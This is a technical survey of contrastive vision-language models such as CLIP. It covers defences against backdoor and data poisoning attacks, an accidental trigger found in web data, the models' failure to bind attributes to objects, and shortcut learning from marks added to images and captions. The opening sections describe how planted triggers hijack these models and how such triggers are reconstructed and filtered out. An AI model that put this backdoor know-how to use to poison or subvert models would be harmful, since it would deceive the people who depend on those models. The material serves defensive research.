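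On 1 million pairs, RoCLIP reduced the success of targeted poisoning from 93.75 to 12.5 percent, and a patch's success from 78 percent to zero. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 9.6 to 6.6 percent, although linear probes improved on most datasets. Much of the protection may come from random cropping and other alterations of the pictures and captions, which are simpler than the pool. In a smaller experiment, these alterations alone reduced the patch's success from 42 to 0.3 percent. Cropping may often remove a mark in the corner, which would make the mark a less reliable cue.

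Huang and colleagues found RoCLIP less dependable. In their tests, it stopped the patch attack, but attacks using a faint overlay still succeeded 51 percent of the time, and targeted poisoning succeeded 100 percent of the time.

Several newer defences first try to find the mark, so that training can counter it directly. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs a pattern that acts like the unknown mark, adds it to clean pictures and trains the model to give their true labels. This reduces the attack's success rate to below 10 percent. *Neural Antidote* (2025) also reconstructs a likely mark, but adjusts only the text prompts that represent the classes. Across seven kinds of planted mark, the average success rate was 0.39 percent. The image encoder presumably still contains the link, so other uses of the encoder would need their own repair.

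Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) look for the mark with a second model that divides pictures into objects (*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*). If CLIP labels a picture "umbrella" and the second model finds no umbrella in it, something else in the picture may be producing that label. Their method detected 87 to 90 percent of marks, and they used the results to choose a smaller set of pairs for retraining.

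All of these repairs require some access to the model. Users of a frozen encoder often have neither its parameters nor suitable clean data, as *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out. This limitation also matters for generative models that take their image tokens from such an encoder.

### Finding planted pairs in the data

A developer who controls the training data can instead remove the planted pairs and retrain the model. Huang and colleagues showed that the strength of the link makes these pairs easier to find. The marked pictures form a tight cluster far from all the others, but a random sample of about a thousand pictures usually contains at most one of them, so a marked picture in the sample has no close neighbours.

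Their method first trains a model on the suspect data, then embeds random batches of pairs and measures how isolated each picture is. The simplest measure is the distance $d_k$ to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 16$. A slightly better one compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of picture $q$. If a picture is 0.9 away from its sixteenth neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.6 away from its own sixteenth neighbour, the score is 1.5. A picture in an evenly filled region has a score near 1. The comparison is useful because pictures of rare subjects all lie somewhat apart.

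With a convolutional encoder, a patched picture had a higher score than a clean one 99.86 percent of the time. But planted pairs were rare. Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million pairs, of which about 230 carried the patch. A threshold that catches 95 percent of those also flags 0.25 percent of the clean pairs, or almost 6,000, so a high score can't prove that a particular pair was planted. The score still works well as a filter. Removing the 10 percent of pairs with the highest scores and training again reduced the patch's success from 100 percent to zero, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 17.0 to 16.2 percent.

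The scores were less reliable with a transformer encoder. They still identified most patched pictures, but when the marks appeared only with true captions, a marked picture outscored a clean one only about 70 percent of the time. The link between mark and caption was also weak in that case. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a convolutional encoder and then training any other model on the remaining data. Scoring the whole collection takes 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but training the model that produces the scores takes about 100 processor-hours.

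### The birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues also ran their method on Conceptual Captions without planting anything, and checked the highest-scoring pictures by hand. Some were notices that an image was no longer available, still paired with the original caption. Others were nearly identical pictures of birthday cakes, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." There were 798 of these cake pictures, about 0.03 percent of the collection and more than twice the number of marked pictures in Carlini and Terzis's main backdoor experiment.

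Huang and colleagues tested whether models had learned an unusually strong link from these pictures by searching for a pattern that would raise any picture's similarity to the cake caption. They started from one of the cake pictures and adjusted both the pattern and the area it covered, with a penalty for covering too much. When they added the resulting pattern to ImageNet pictures, it succeeded 92 percent of the time on their own model. A pattern found the same way succeeded 99 percent of the time on a model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces CLIP.

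Such a search might find a powerful pattern for any caption, so they repeated it twice with a caption about great white sharks. Those patterns succeeded only 45 and 13 percent of the time. This supports their conclusion that the cakes act as an accidental trigger, but the comparison isn't quite equal, because the shark searches started from random noise instead of a relevant picture.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, Huang and colleagues counted the cakes in a smaller collection than Conceptual 12M, on which OpenCLIP trained the released model. They infer from the recovered pattern that the model learned the same trigger. Second, the link between a cake and a caption about cakes is correct but abnormally strong, since a cake-like pattern overrides whatever else the picture shows. Training a model without the cake pictures and repeating the search would test more directly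 whether those pictures are the cause.

Searches of this kind can also find trigger-like features that don't come from any identifiable set of repeated pairs. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for planted links in text encoders by searching for an added token embedding that overrides the rest of a sentence. They also found one in OpenAI's original CLIP. They attribute it to a general weakness of the model, similar to the noise patterns that can mislead a classifier on almost any picture. They distinguish it from planted links by how the loss changes around it. The evidence for the cakes is stronger because the repeated pictures and their shared caption are in a public dataset that anyone can inspect.

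## 2022 to 2026: Matching attributes to the right objects

CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, can barely tell "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere", even though a contrastive model can learn to respond to a planted patch from a few hundred pictures. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) measured this failure on ordinary photographs. A *bag of words* is a list of a text's words without their order, and the two cube-and-sphere captions have the same one.

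The ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) benchmark uses Visual Genome, a set of over 100,000 photographs in which people have labelled objects, attributes and relations. The attribute test uses pictures with two reasonably large objects, each picture cropped to the smallest box that contains both. Each picture has a true caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The model has to give the true caption the higher score, so guessing succeeds half the time. The attribute test has 28,748 cases. Another 23,937 cases swap the two objects in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

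CLIP chose the true caption in 62 percent of the attribute cases and 59 percent of the relation cases. Flava got 73 percent on attributes but only 25 percent on relations, much worse than guessing. BLIP and X-VLM got 88 and 87 percent on attributes. But BLIP still gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81 percent for a picture of a grazing horse.

### Matching captions without word order

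Earlier evaluations had missed this problem because most of them measured retrieval, in which a model picks the caption for a picture out of thousands. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated such a test on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, after shuffling the words of every caption. CLIP's first choice was right 50 percent of the time with intact captions and 34 percent with shuffled ones. BLIP fell from 81 to 69 percent. The researchers call these losses marginal, which seems an understatement for CLIP, since it lost about a third of its correct matches. But the captions belonged to 5,000 different pictures, so 34 percent is still far above chance, and CLIP can clearly make many of the matches without using word order.

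Contrastive training uses the same task as retrieval, so a model can reach a low loss without using word order unless a batch contains captions that arrange the same words differently. Such captions are rare. As a rough estimate, suppose all captions have the form "red cube and blue sphere", and 100 adjectives and 1,000 nouns combine at random. The chance that two captions differ only in which adjective goes with which noun is 2 in 10 billion. A batch of 32,768 captions contains about 540 million pairs, so roughly one batch in nine would contain such a pair. Real words don't combine at random, so some swaps are more common than this and others, such as a green fire engine on red grass, hardly ever occur.

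Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that ignoring word order is a shortcut. The model learns correct links, but they leave out part of what the caption says.

### Hard negatives

The obvious remedy is to add swapped captions to the batch. A wrong answer that closely resembles the right one is called a *hard negative*. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made one for each caption by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives or other parts. The similarity table has a row for each of the $N$ pictures and a column for each of the $2N$ captions. The swapped captions count as wrong answers in every row, but no loss is computed down their columns because no picture matches them. The batch also includes similar pictures, which the researchers found by comparing CLIP's image embeddings.

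If a model represents only which words a caption contains, the true caption and its swapped version have the same similarity to the picture. The true caption then gets a probability of at most one half, so the loss for that row can't fall below $\ln 2 = 0.69$, however well the model recognises colours and shapes. At a temperature of 0.1, the gradient on the true match stays at 5 or more, whereas it shrank to 0.18 in the earlier example of two pairs with printed numbers. To reduce the loss further, a model that already recognises the separate words must learn how they fit together.

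Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained OpenAI's CLIP further on COCO with these additions and called the result NegCLIP. For comparison, they also trained it on COCO in the ordinary way:

| Test | CLIP | Ordinary further training | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Word order (COCO) | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| ImageNet classification | 75% | 74% | 72% |

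In the word-order test, the model chooses between a true caption and four scrambled ones, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Ordinary further training made CLIP worse at this but better at retrieval on COCO, which fits the argument that the usual loss doesn't reward word order. Hard negatives helped most on word order, where the wrong captions in the test look most like those in training. On attributes, NegCLIP scored only six points higher than the model with ordinary further training.

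### Tests that a text-only model can pass

People can tell that a caption like "the grass is eating the horse" is probably false without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested Vera, a language model that rates how plausible a statement is and receives no image, on ARO and two similar benchmarks. On ARO's attribute test, Vera chose the true caption 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for the best of 17 CLIP models. On nine of the ten tasks in these benchmarks, Vera or a grammar checker beat every CLIP model.

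This flaw casts doubt on high scores. BLIP's 88 percent on attributes is only about five points above the score of a model that wasn't given the pictures. The gains from hard negatives are also suspect, because a text encoder trained on swapped captions could learn to place odd-sounding sentences far from all pictures. The flaw doesn't explain CLIP's low scores, since CLIP did badly even though the wording often gave the answer away.

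Hsieh and colleagues therefore built a benchmark without these clues. They asked ChatGPT to write fluent, plausible but wrong captions, then checked by hand that each was wrong for its picture. They scored both captions in every pair with Vera and the grammar checker, and placed each pair on a 100 by 100 grid according to the difference in each score. They then kept equal numbers of pairs from each cell and the cell opposite it across the centre. In the resulting 7,512 pairs, the wrong caption scores higher as often as the true one, and Vera's accuracy falls to about 49 percent.

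On the 666 pairs with swapped attributes, OpenAI's seven CLIP models scored between 62 and 68 percent. The highest-scoring model, which had 2.5 billion parameters, reached 75 percent, and people scored 100 percent. The same model scored 97 percent when the wrong caption named a different object, so it nearly always identified which objects were present but often failed to match attributes to them.

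Most of the benefit of hard negatives disappeared on the new benchmark, SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP on COCO with swapped captions as hard negatives and compared it with a model given ordinary further training. The hard negatives raised accuracy from 69 to 94 percent on swapped captions made by the older rules, but only from 71 to 76 percent on SugarCrepe's. The model had apparently learned mostly to recognise the artificial captions.

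### What each encoder represents

A low score on these tests could mean that the encoders don't represent which attribute belongs to which object, or that the comparison between their outputs doesn't use that information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested each encoder on its own to distinguish these possibilities.

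The researchers used computer-generated scenes with two objects: coloured geometric shapes in CLEVR and animals in PUG:SPAR. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's colour and texture depend on whether it is on the left or the right, so a classifier could use position instead of learning which attributes belong to which animal. The researchers made a new version, PUG:SPARE, without that clue. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe on frozen CLIP embeddings to answer one question, such as what colour the cube is. On new CLEVR scenes, the probes were right 96 percent of the time for image embeddings and 100 percent for text embeddings. CLIP itself chose the true caption over one with the attributes swapped 58 percent of the time for these scenes.

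With eight colours, random guessing would be right about 12 percent of the time. A better baseline is about 50 percent, because an embedding that records both colours without their pairing still narrows the choice to two. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to identify which attributes a scene contained without connecting them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66 percent for images and 85 percent for text. Probes on the real CLIP encoders did clearly better, but a probe can recover a good deal of the pairing even from an encoder whose training did not require it.

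Uselis and colleagues later also tested untrained encoders with random weights. Probes identified the objects in a scene 71 percent of the time from an untrained image encoder and 96 percent from CLIP's. For text, the figures were 60 and 100 percent. Some information about which attributes belong to which object therefore survives just because a large network transforms different scenes into different vectors. CLIP's training evidently makes that information much easier to read out, although the loss gives little direct reward for doing so.

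As Koishigarina and colleagues added objects to a scene, the accuracy of probes on the image encoder fell from about 90 to about 60 percent, while that of probes on the text encoder stayed above 80 percent. A caption describes each object in separate words, but the image encoder has to separate the objects itself. They also tried a search task like Treisman and Gelade's, with a red sphere hidden among green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier on the image embedding detected the red sphere more than 80 percent of the time with up to 35 objects in view, but zero-shot classification with captions was no better than guessing.

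### One linear map

Two encoders can both represent the pairing and still fail to agree on it, because cosine similarity compares embeddings coordinate by coordinate. In a small invented example, the first coordinate records that the scene contains red, blue, a cube and a sphere. The image encoder records the pairing in the second coordinate, and the text encoder records it in the third:

| | Red cube, blue sphere | Blue cube, red sphere |
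|---|---|---|
| Image embedding | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, −0.5, 0) |
| Text embedding | (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, −0.5) |

A probe can recover the pairing from either embedding. But every picture has a similarity of 1/1.25 = 0.8 with both captions, so similarity doesn't distinguish the correct caption from the swapped one. If we multiply the text embeddings by a matrix that moves the third coordinate into the second, the similarity rises to 1 for the correct caption and falls to 0.6 for the swapped one.

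Koishigarina and colleagues tried this on CLIP. Their method, LABCLIP, leaves both encoders frozen and learns one matrix $A$ for the text embeddings, so the score becomes

$$\langle f_{\text{image}}(x),\,A\,f_{\text{text}}(c)\rangle$$

The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and training uses the contrastive loss with swapped captions as hard negatives. It has about 590,000 entries, while CLIP has 428 million parameters. On new scenes, the map recovered most of what the probes had found:

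| Scenes | Image probe | Text probe | CLIP, true or swapped caption | LABCLIP, same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

They also compared the weights of the image and text probes. On CLEVR, the cosine similarity between them was 0.20 with the original text embeddings and 0.75 with the mapped ones. On PUG:SPARE, it rose from 0.09 to 0.65. Before the mapping, the two encoders had represented the pairing along different directions, as in the invented example.

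The gains on photographs were smaller. A map trained on COCO raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62 to 74 percent, about the same as NegCLIP. Some of this gain probably comes from training on COCO, since SugarCrepe also uses COCO pictures and Hsieh and colleagues reached 71 percent there without hard negatives. A map trained on Conceptual Captions, which SugarCrepe does not use, reached 68 percent. On ARO's attribute test, the map trained on COCO raised accuracy only from 63 to 69 percent. Either the photographs contain pairings that the encoders represent less well, or no single linear map can align them all. The map also made the encoders slightly worse at classifying single objects.

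The method doesn't change the stored image embeddings, so a company with a large image database could add the map without reprocessing its images.

### Captions that make pairing unnecessary

Swapped captions are rare in ordinary data, but Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, suspected that the details captions omit also matter. People often describe only the object that stands out and seldom mention its colour or size. If every caption in a batch names a different object, the model can match each caption to its image without connecting any attribute to an object.

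Testing this on web data would require detailed labels for millions of pictures, so Gurung and colleagues built an artificial dataset called MADMAN. Each picture is a three-by-three grid with one or two handwritten digits. A digit can vary in colour, size, rotation and thickness, and may have a swelling or a fracture. A caption might read "small yellow 7 and large blue 4". The researchers controlled how often pictures and captions contained two digits, how many attributes a caption mentioned, and how often one digit was *salient*, meaning that it sat in the centre cell and the caption named it first.

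To choose realistic settings, the researchers manually examined 100 picture-caption pairs from Conceptual 12M, a dataset collected from the web. About 95 percent of the pictures showed several objects, and over 90 percent had at least one that stood out. Captions mentioned around 60 percent of the objects and gave most of them no attributes. To match this, they used an average of 0.57 attributes per digit.

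They then trained small CLIP models from scratch, three for each setting, and tested them on true captions and versions with one attribute swapped. A case counted only if the model recognised the attribute on both digits, so failures of recognition didn't lower the score. The best settings they found had two digits in every picture and caption, no salient digits, and an average of 3.5 attributes per digit. Starting from these, they changed one property at a time to its realistic value. In the table, the last column averages their results over all six attributes, and guessing would give 50 percent:

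| Training data | Colour | All six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings | 95% | 83% |
| Both digits in only 60% of captions | 96% | 84% |
| Two digits in only 95% of pictures | 84% | 82% |
| A salient digit in 90% of pictures | 56% | 57% |
| 0.57 attributes per digit | 51% | 55% |
| All four at realistic values | 50% | 52% |

Either a high rate of salient digits or a shortage of attributes was enough to bring accuracy close to guessing. Leaving a digit out of 40 percent of the captions did not hurt accuracy when the other settings were good. But in separate runs with fewer attributes per digit, captions that named both digits improved the pairing of attributes with digits.

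The result for salience is a little surprising because those captions still described both digits, so missing descriptions can't explain it. Gurung and colleagues suggest that the model could match most pairs by representing mainly the attributes of the central digit, which the caption always described first. This would be a shortcut based on position. But their experiment changed the digits' positions in the image and their order in the caption together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

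Accuracy began to fall again when captions averaged more than 3.5 attributes per digit. If a caption lists nearly everything about both digits, the unordered list of words is usually enough to identify the picture, without matching attributes to digits.

A larger batch should contain more near-matches, and a larger embedding has more room for detail. With realistic data, increasing the batch from 16 to 256 and the embedding from 32 to 256 numbers raised the average only from 52 to 59 percent, although rotation reached 74 percent. With the best data, the same changes brought every attribute to at least 98 percent. With realistic data, adding swapped captions as hard negatives helped more than increasing size. It raised the average to 67 percent and colour from 50 to 77 percent, but both figures remained far below the results with the best data.

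These experiments are the most direct causal tests of how training data affect attribute-object binding, since only the data changed between runs. It is less certain whether the same properties matter most in web data, because a salient object in a photograph isn't always central or first in its caption, and 100 pairs is a small sample for estimating realistic values. Gurung and colleagues suggest testing the idea on real captions by sometimes leaving out the most prominent object.

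### Scenes as sums of objects

The probes showed that CLIP's embeddings contain the pairing, but not in what form. Uselis and colleagues began with two definitions. A model has *concept recognition* if it scores every attribute in a scene above every attribute that isn't there. For the picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, "red" and "blue" must both beat "green". It has *object recognition* if the same holds for whole objects:

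$$\min_{o\,\in\,\text{scene}} s(x,o)\;>\;\max_{o'\,\notin\,\text{scene}} s(x,o')$$

Here $s(x,o)$ is the similarity between the picture and a description of the object, so "red cube" and "blue sphere" must both score higher than "blue cube". Uselis and colleagues say that a model binds if it has both abilities. They use "cross-modal binding" to mean attribute-object binding measured by comparing the outputs of the two encoders, and "uni-modal binding" to mean attribute-object binding measured with a probe on one encoder.

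They found that the embedding of a scene is close to the sum of one vector for each object. To estimate the vector for a red cube, they averaged the embeddings of all scenes that contained one. They then added the vectors for two objects and compared the sum with the real embedding of a scene containing both. $R^2$, the share of the variation between scenes that the sums account for, was 0.90 for CLIP's text embeddings and 0.75 for images from PUG:SPARE. When they computed separate averages for each position an object could occupy, $R^2$ rose to 0.92 and 0.84.

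This structure makes it possible to edit a scene's embedding by arithmetic. Uselis and colleagues took the embedding of a CLEVR scene, subtracted the vector for one object, such as a red cube, and added the vector for another, such as a blue cube. The nearest stored embedding was always that of the intended scene when the scene's two objects differed in both colour and shape. When they shared a colour or a shape, the edit succeeded only 38 percent of the time, perhaps because two red objects, for example, are represented partly by the same direction.

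If the vector for a red cube were simply a vector for "red" plus a vector for "cube", the two scenes would have identical sums:

$$(\text{red}+\text{cube})+(\text{blue}+\text{sphere})=(\text{blue}+\text{cube})+(\text{red}+\text{sphere})$$

So the pairing must lie in the difference between an object's vector and the sum of its attribute vectors. This difference is small, since sums of attribute vectors alone explained 83 to 84 percent of the variation in text embeddings, almost as much as sums of object vectors did. But it is important for identifying objects. When the researchers subtracted the attribute vectors from image embeddings, probes could hardly identify the attributes any more but still identified the objects 85 percent of the time. When they subtracted the object vectors instead, probes identified the objects only 1 percent of the time.

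### Whether the two encoders can share a rule

An encoder's *binding function* maps a list of objects and their attributes to the embedding of the scene. CLIP has one for images and one for text. For CLIP to match a picture with its caption, the two functions must produce similar embeddings for the same scene, including scenes that combine objects and attributes in ways not found in the training data.

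Uselis and colleagues argue that the image and text encoders are much more likely to produce matching vectors for new combinations if both follow a simple rule. Under this rule, each encoder forms the vector for a red cube from "red" and "cube" in the same way as for every other combination. Examples of red spheres and blue cubes then also help determine the vector for a red cube in both encoders. If each combination instead has its own arbitrary vector, the encoders' vectors can match for every combination in the training data and still differ for a new one.

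To see whether CLIP follows a simple rule, the researchers trained small networks to predict its embeddings from lists of attributes. The training scenes contained some of the possible objects, and the test scenes contained only the others. From the best networks' predictions for CLIP's image encoder, a linear probe identified attributes correctly 97 percent of the time but objects only 17 percent. For the text encoder, the figures were 100 and 21 percent. Two other prediction methods, based on decision trees, did no better at identifying objects, so the failure doesn't seem to be specific to one method.

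A rule as simple as multiplication can pair attributes with objects. For example, let red be 3, blue 1, cube 4 and sphere 1. Adding all four numbers gives 9 both for a red cube with a blue sphere and for a blue cube with a red sphere. Multiplying within each object and then adding gives 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13 for the first scene but 1 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 for the second. The same multiplication applies to any new combination of familiar attributes.

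Uselis and colleagues then trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with one or two objects. They varied the number of possible objects and the share used in training, and again tested only on scenes made from the rest. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half to pair attributes reliably in new objects. With 2,500 or more, about 30 percent was enough. With 125,000, object recognition jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30 to 40 percent.

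Small networks could also predict the binding functions of the models that succeeded. Across about 500 trained models, those that handled new objects better also had embeddings that were better described by a formula with products. That formula almost completely failed to describe CLIP's embeddings of objects. Most of the scenes in these experiments were lists of symbols, but the results held for encoders trained on simple images of coloured squares with coloured borders, even with noise and overlap.

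The experiments show that two separate encoders can learn a general rule for pairing, but they don't show that CLIP would learn one under its usual training if it saw more combinations. These runs trained the model to match scenes with full descriptions of single objects, and they included wrong objects with swapped attributes. Web captions provide little of either. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnosis of complexity also depends on the prediction methods used, since another method might find a simple rule that these missed.

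### How the explanations fit together

Each explanation addresses a different part of the failure. Koishigarina and colleagues trace it to the comparison between the two encoders, both of which represent which attributes belong to which objects. Gurung and colleagues explain why training did so little to make the encoders agree on these pairings. Uselis and colleagues suggest why agreement on some combinations may not extend to others. All three groups found that CLIP-like models can match attributes to objects with suitable training, so using two separate encoders doesn't by itself prevent this. Their results also fit the original argument that the usual loss can be low even when a model doesn't learn the pairings.

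The success of one linear map is compatible with the claim that CLIP's binding function is complex, because the tests held back different things. A probe for the colour of a cube can't learn to output "red" unless its training data contain red cubes, so the probes were tested on new scenes made of familiar objects. Koishigarina and colleagues likewise say that their tests of LABCLIP cover pairing but not generalisation to new combinations. The small networks trained to imitate CLIP, however, were tested on objects they had never seen. A linear map can align vectors for familiar objects even if no simple rule produced those vectors, but there is less reason to expect it to work for unfamiliar ones.

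The evidence is strongest that the comparison fails in simple scenes, where the probes and the map agree closely. It is weaker for photographs, where LABCLIP still does much worse than people. The data explanation has the best controlled experiments, but they use digits and very small models. The complexity explanation is the most tentative, because the models that learned a simple rule differed from CLIP in their data and training task as well as their coverage. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for a cause in neurons of CLIP's image encoder that respond to several features at once, but found that this overlap correlated only weakly with how well the embeddings separate those features.

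Gurung and colleagues describe CLIP's representations as bags of words, while Koishigarina and colleagues found that each encoder represents which attributes belong to which objects. The digit experiments can't settle this disagreement, because they measured pairing only by comparing pictures with captions. Separately probing the image and text encoders of the models in those experiments would show whether poor captions keep the encoders from representing the pairing, or only from representing it in the same way as each other.

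## 2024: Marks shared by image and caption displace the content

A mark that appears on both a picture and its caption can stop a model from learning which objects the picture contains, which even a model that ignores word order can learn. Bleeker and colleagues showed this by laying handwritten digits over photographs and appending the same digits to the captions.

Bleeker and colleagues put six digits across the top of each photograph and added the same six digits to the end of each of its five captions. They picked a random handwritten example of each digit every time, so a model had to recognise the digits rather than memorise particular pixels. They put the digits on the photograph after any random cropping, so cropping couldn't remove them.

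They compared four kinds of training data:

- no numbers
- a unique number for each photograph and its captions
- numbers on only the photographs or only the captions
- random numbers from a limited range, so that several pairs in a batch may share one

They tested two models. One was a version of OpenAI's CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, which they trained further for five passes through the data. The other was VSE++, a much smaller model, which they trained from scratch for 30 passes with the same loss as CLIP. The photographs came from COCO, which has about 123,000, and from Flickr30k, a similar collection of 31,000.

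In the test, a model ranks all captions for each photograph and all photographs for each caption. Recall at $k$ is the percentage of rankings with a correct match among the first $k$ results. Bleeker and colleagues added recall at 1, 5 and 10 in both directions to get the *recall sum*, which is 600 for a perfect model.

### Results without the numbers

When the test data also had unique numbers, both models trained on such numbers scored a perfect 600. Without numbers in the test data, their scores were much lower:

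| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with unique numbers | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | about 3.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | about 0.6 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | about 3.2 |
| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | about 0.6 |

The last column is calculated from the sizes of the test sets, which contain 1,000 and 5,000 photographs. VSE++ did no better than random ranking, so it had learned nothing about the photographs that helped it match them to captions.

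CLIP kept some of its ability, but its scores fell below their level before the further training. On COCO, its first choice of caption was right for 13.6 percent of photographs, compared with 63.8 percent after training without numbers. The drop on Flickr30k was smaller, perhaps because Flickr30k is a quarter of the size, so five passes through it involve far fewer training steps. The Flickr30k result also varied most between runs, but its standard deviation over three runs was about 12 points (a variance of 145), which is small compared with the drop of 107. A second set of runs averaged 436.7.

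Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions did almost no harm. CLIP's scores didn't fall at all, and VSE++ lost a little when the numbers were only on the captions, mainly on COCO. So the damage came from the link the numbers made between image and caption, not from clutter. Models trained with digits on every photograph but none on the captions also did well when the digits were removed, so the damage can't be explained by the mere absence of digits the models were used to seeing.

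In the runs with fewer possible numbers, CLIP's scores didn't change when every pair carried the same number. As the range of numbers grew, both models gradually did better on test data with numbers and worse on test data without them.

The range matters because it determines how far a model can lower its loss by reading the numbers alone. A model that reads them perfectly but has learned nothing else can narrow the choice to the pairs that share a number. Its best possible loss is the average logarithm of how many pairs that leaves. In a batch of 64, this loss is 4.2 if all the pairs share one number. It falls to about 2.1 with eight possible numbers, 0.6 with 64, and 0.04 with 1,024, which leaves almost nothing to gain from the photographs.

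Bleeker and colleagues conclude that CLIP suppressed features it had learned earlier. That may be right, but retrieval measures only how well the two encoders' outputs match. CLIP's trouble with attributes showed that both encoders can represent information that comparing their outputs doesn't detect. Probing the frozen encoders would show whether they had lost the information.

### Evidence from images alone

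Earlier experiments without captions did use probes. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) trained an encoder to match two randomly altered copies of the same picture. They laid a handwritten digit over each ImageNet picture, so that both copies contained it, and varied the number of different digit images. As that number increased, a linear probe got better at recognising the digits and much worse at recognising the objects. The number of digit images had little effect on models trained with ImageNet labels.

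An ordinary object can have the same effect if it is large enough. Chen and colleagues also trained encoders on pictures of two handwritten digits, one 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. When both were 20 pixels wide, a probe recognised digits of that size 98.7 percent of the time. When the other digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the small digit fell to 20.3 percent, close to the 16.5 percent for an untrained network, while accuracy on the large digit stayed above 99 percent. At a lower temperature, accuracy on the small digit was higher, at 39.9 percent, but the trend was the same. An encoder trained with labels for both digits recognised the small one 99 percent of the time.

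These results make it more plausible that the numbers in Bleeker and colleagues' experiment kept content out of the embeddings rather than only worsening the match between them. They also suggest that prominence matters independently of word order in a caption. Gurung and colleagues had changed the two together in their digit experiments.

### An argument from information

Bleeker and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on the information a photograph shares with its captions. In their example, a photograph has the captions "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and car on a street". Both mention the boats and the car, but only the first mentions that the car is red, and only the second mentions the street.

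The argument builds on definitions from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*. An image embedding $z$ is *sufficient* for a caption $c$ if it keeps everything that the image $x$ reveals about that caption:

$$I(z;c)=I(x;c)$$

It is *minimal sufficient* if it also contains as little other information about the image as possible. For the caption with the red car, such an embedding would record the boats, the car and the colour, but not the street. Wang and colleagues argue that contrastive training approximately produces minimal sufficient embeddings, because everything a model learns about one side of a pair comes from the other side.

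Bleeker and colleagues call an image embedding *task-optimal* if it is sufficient for all of the image's captions. If $S$ is the information that both captions share with the image, and $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the parts that only one caption mentions, a task-optimal embedding contains

$$R=S+C_A+C_B$$

A minimal sufficient embedding for caption $A$ contains only $S+C_A$. If boats and cars account for four bits, the colour for one and the street for one, the embedding has five of the six relevant bits. By Bleeker and colleagues' theorem, contrastive training therefore never produces task-optimal embeddings when captions differ in this way.

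The weak point is the assumption that the encoder becomes minimal sufficient for one caption at a time. An image encoder gives a photograph the same embedding whichever caption it is paired with, and each pass through the data uses all five captions. Dropping the street makes the caption that mentions it harder to match, so an encoder that represents both the colour and the street should have a lower average loss than one that drops either. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an embedding that is sufficient for a caption chosen at random from the two has to keep both details.

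The theorem also predicts a different loss of information from the one observed. At most, it would explain why a model misses details that only some captions mention. But VSE++ also failed to learn about the boats and the car, which every caption mentions. A sufficient embedding would contain those as well as the number. Bleeker and colleagues likewise write that the model's score should not have dropped to zero if it had learned everything common to the image and all its captions.

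The experiment also gave all five captions the same number, so it did not vary what distinguishes one caption from another. Bleeker and colleagues say it remains unclear how much caption-specific information these models capture, and they suggest giving each caption its own mark to find out.

### Why the loss doesn't ask for more

A better explanation is that the contrastive loss stops rewarding new information too early. Picking the right caption from $N$ candidates takes at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a batch of 128 pairs needs only seven. Chen and colleagues showed that this limit is hard to overcome with larger batches, because each additional bit requires doubling the batch size, and thirty bits would require more than a billion pairs.

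A unique number for each of 31,000 photographs carries about 15 bits, more than enough to distinguish the pairs in any ordinary batch. Once a model can read the numbers, the gradient shrinks, as it did in the example of two pairs with printed numbers. The same thing happens in Chen and colleagues' experiments on images with extra channels of random bits. With fewer than 15 bits, an encoder trained on small photographs learned to ignore the visible picture completely.

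In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved a related result. Under idealised conditions, with unlimited false matches and evenly distributed features, two encoders can reach the lowest possible loss for any given feature, one that distinguishes the feature's values and one that ignores it. Reaching the lowest loss therefore doesn't determine whether a model learns about boats, which depends on which solution training finds first.

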